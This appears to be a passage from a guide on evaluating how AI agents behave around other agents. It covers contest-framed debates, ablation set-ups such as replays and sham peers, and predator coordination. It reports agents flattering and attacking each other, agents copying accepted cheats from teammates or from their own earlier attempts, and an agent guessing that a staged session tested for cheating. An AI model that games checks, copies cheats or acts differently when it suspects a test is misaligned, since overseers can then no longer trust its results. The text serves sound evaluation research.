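Instructions can change how the same agents treat one another. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models debate a question under two sets of instructions. One described an ordinary group discussion, and the other described a contest with a single winner, in which losers would be removed from the platform. An AI judge scored the agents' messages for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on others and flattery, and the researchers combined these scores into a measure of excessive competition.

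| Task | Competition score, ordinary | Competition score, contest | Accuracy or factuality, ordinary | Accuracy or factuality, contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult factual searches | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

Framing the debate as a contest made it more hostile and less reliable, especially on tasks without a single correct answer. Both conditions had the same four models, so the difference comes from the framing and not from the presence of other models. The comparison can't show how any of the models would have done alone.

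Agents that behaved less competitively didn't always give better answers. When Ma and colleagues added an impartial judge that commented on every round, the competition score on the factual searches fell from 0.19 to 0.08, but accuracy also fell, from 0.20 to 0.10. They suggest that the comments made the agents agree too soon and discouraged the speculation that a hard search needs.

### Separating the causes

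To find out why an agent behaves differently around other agents, an evaluator can start with a solo run and add one factor at a time.

| Set-up | What it adds to the one above |
|---|---|
| The agent alone, with solo instructions | |
| The agent alone, with team instructions | The wording |
| The same, with the peers' work shown as plain text | The information |
| The same work, attributed to peers | The belief that others produced it |
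| Live peers | Peers that can respond to the agent |

The difference between neighbouring rows is the effect of the added factor. All the runs should be the same length, because agents can change over a long session even without co-players, as copies of one model did when each wrote alone about a budget.

Matching the instructions costs almost nothing. In Vaid's study, it showed that the first-round rise in cheating had nothing to do with teammates.

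Attributing a text to someone else often has only a modest effect on an agent's behaviour. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's work, all 84 agents copied it, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. So most of the copying didn't require a teammate. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, attributing the same text to named people lowered the average rating of the final answers by only 0.07 to 0.15 on a five-point scale. Repeating the text six times without names made little difference.

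In a replay, the evaluator records what the co-players did in one session and shows it to every focal agent, so that all of them get the same input. Replays work best when the recorded work comes from real co-players. In one of Vaid's comparisons, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats that other agents had written, but only 11 of 84 that the experimenters had written. An evaluator who had used only the experimenters' cheats would have badly underestimated how often agents copy cheats from each other.

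A replayed peer, however, can't respond to the focal agent. In a conversation, it may answer a point the focal agent never made, and in a warehouse, it may drive straight into the focal robot. A scripted peer avoids the worst of these failures because it can react by fixed rules, which are the same for every agent tested. But the focal agent's choices still affect what the script does next, so two agents may no longer receive identical input.

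A sham peer is visible to the agent but can't affect its reward. In the small orchard, a sham C would move among the trees without removing any apples. If A hurries when it sees a rival, it would clear the trees in 15 minutes instead of 20. Its score would be 60 in both cases, so an evaluator would have to record A's actions as well as its score to detect the change.

In the reverse control, apples disappear at the rate C picks them, but A sees no rival. A then picks 3 apples a minute and scores 45, the figure missing from the start of this section. The control works less well if A changes its speed because it notices how quickly the trees are emptying.

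Sham peers are also less useful if the agent realises they are fake. One agent in the DeepMind swarm correctly guessed that its problems were meant to test for cheating, so evaluators can't assume that agents will mistake a staged session for a real one.

Even real co-players can behave similarly without influencing each other. On the smaller grid, the trained predators that Atif and colleagues studied arrived at a capture together more often than random predators in 20 of 24 combinations of learning methods and physical limits. But two predators that each chased the nearest prey would also end up together, even if they ignored each other. Atif and colleagues therefore replaced each predator's partner with one that moved at random and measured how much the remaining predator could add to captures. The trained pair did better than expected from these individual contributions in only two of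 the 24 combinations.
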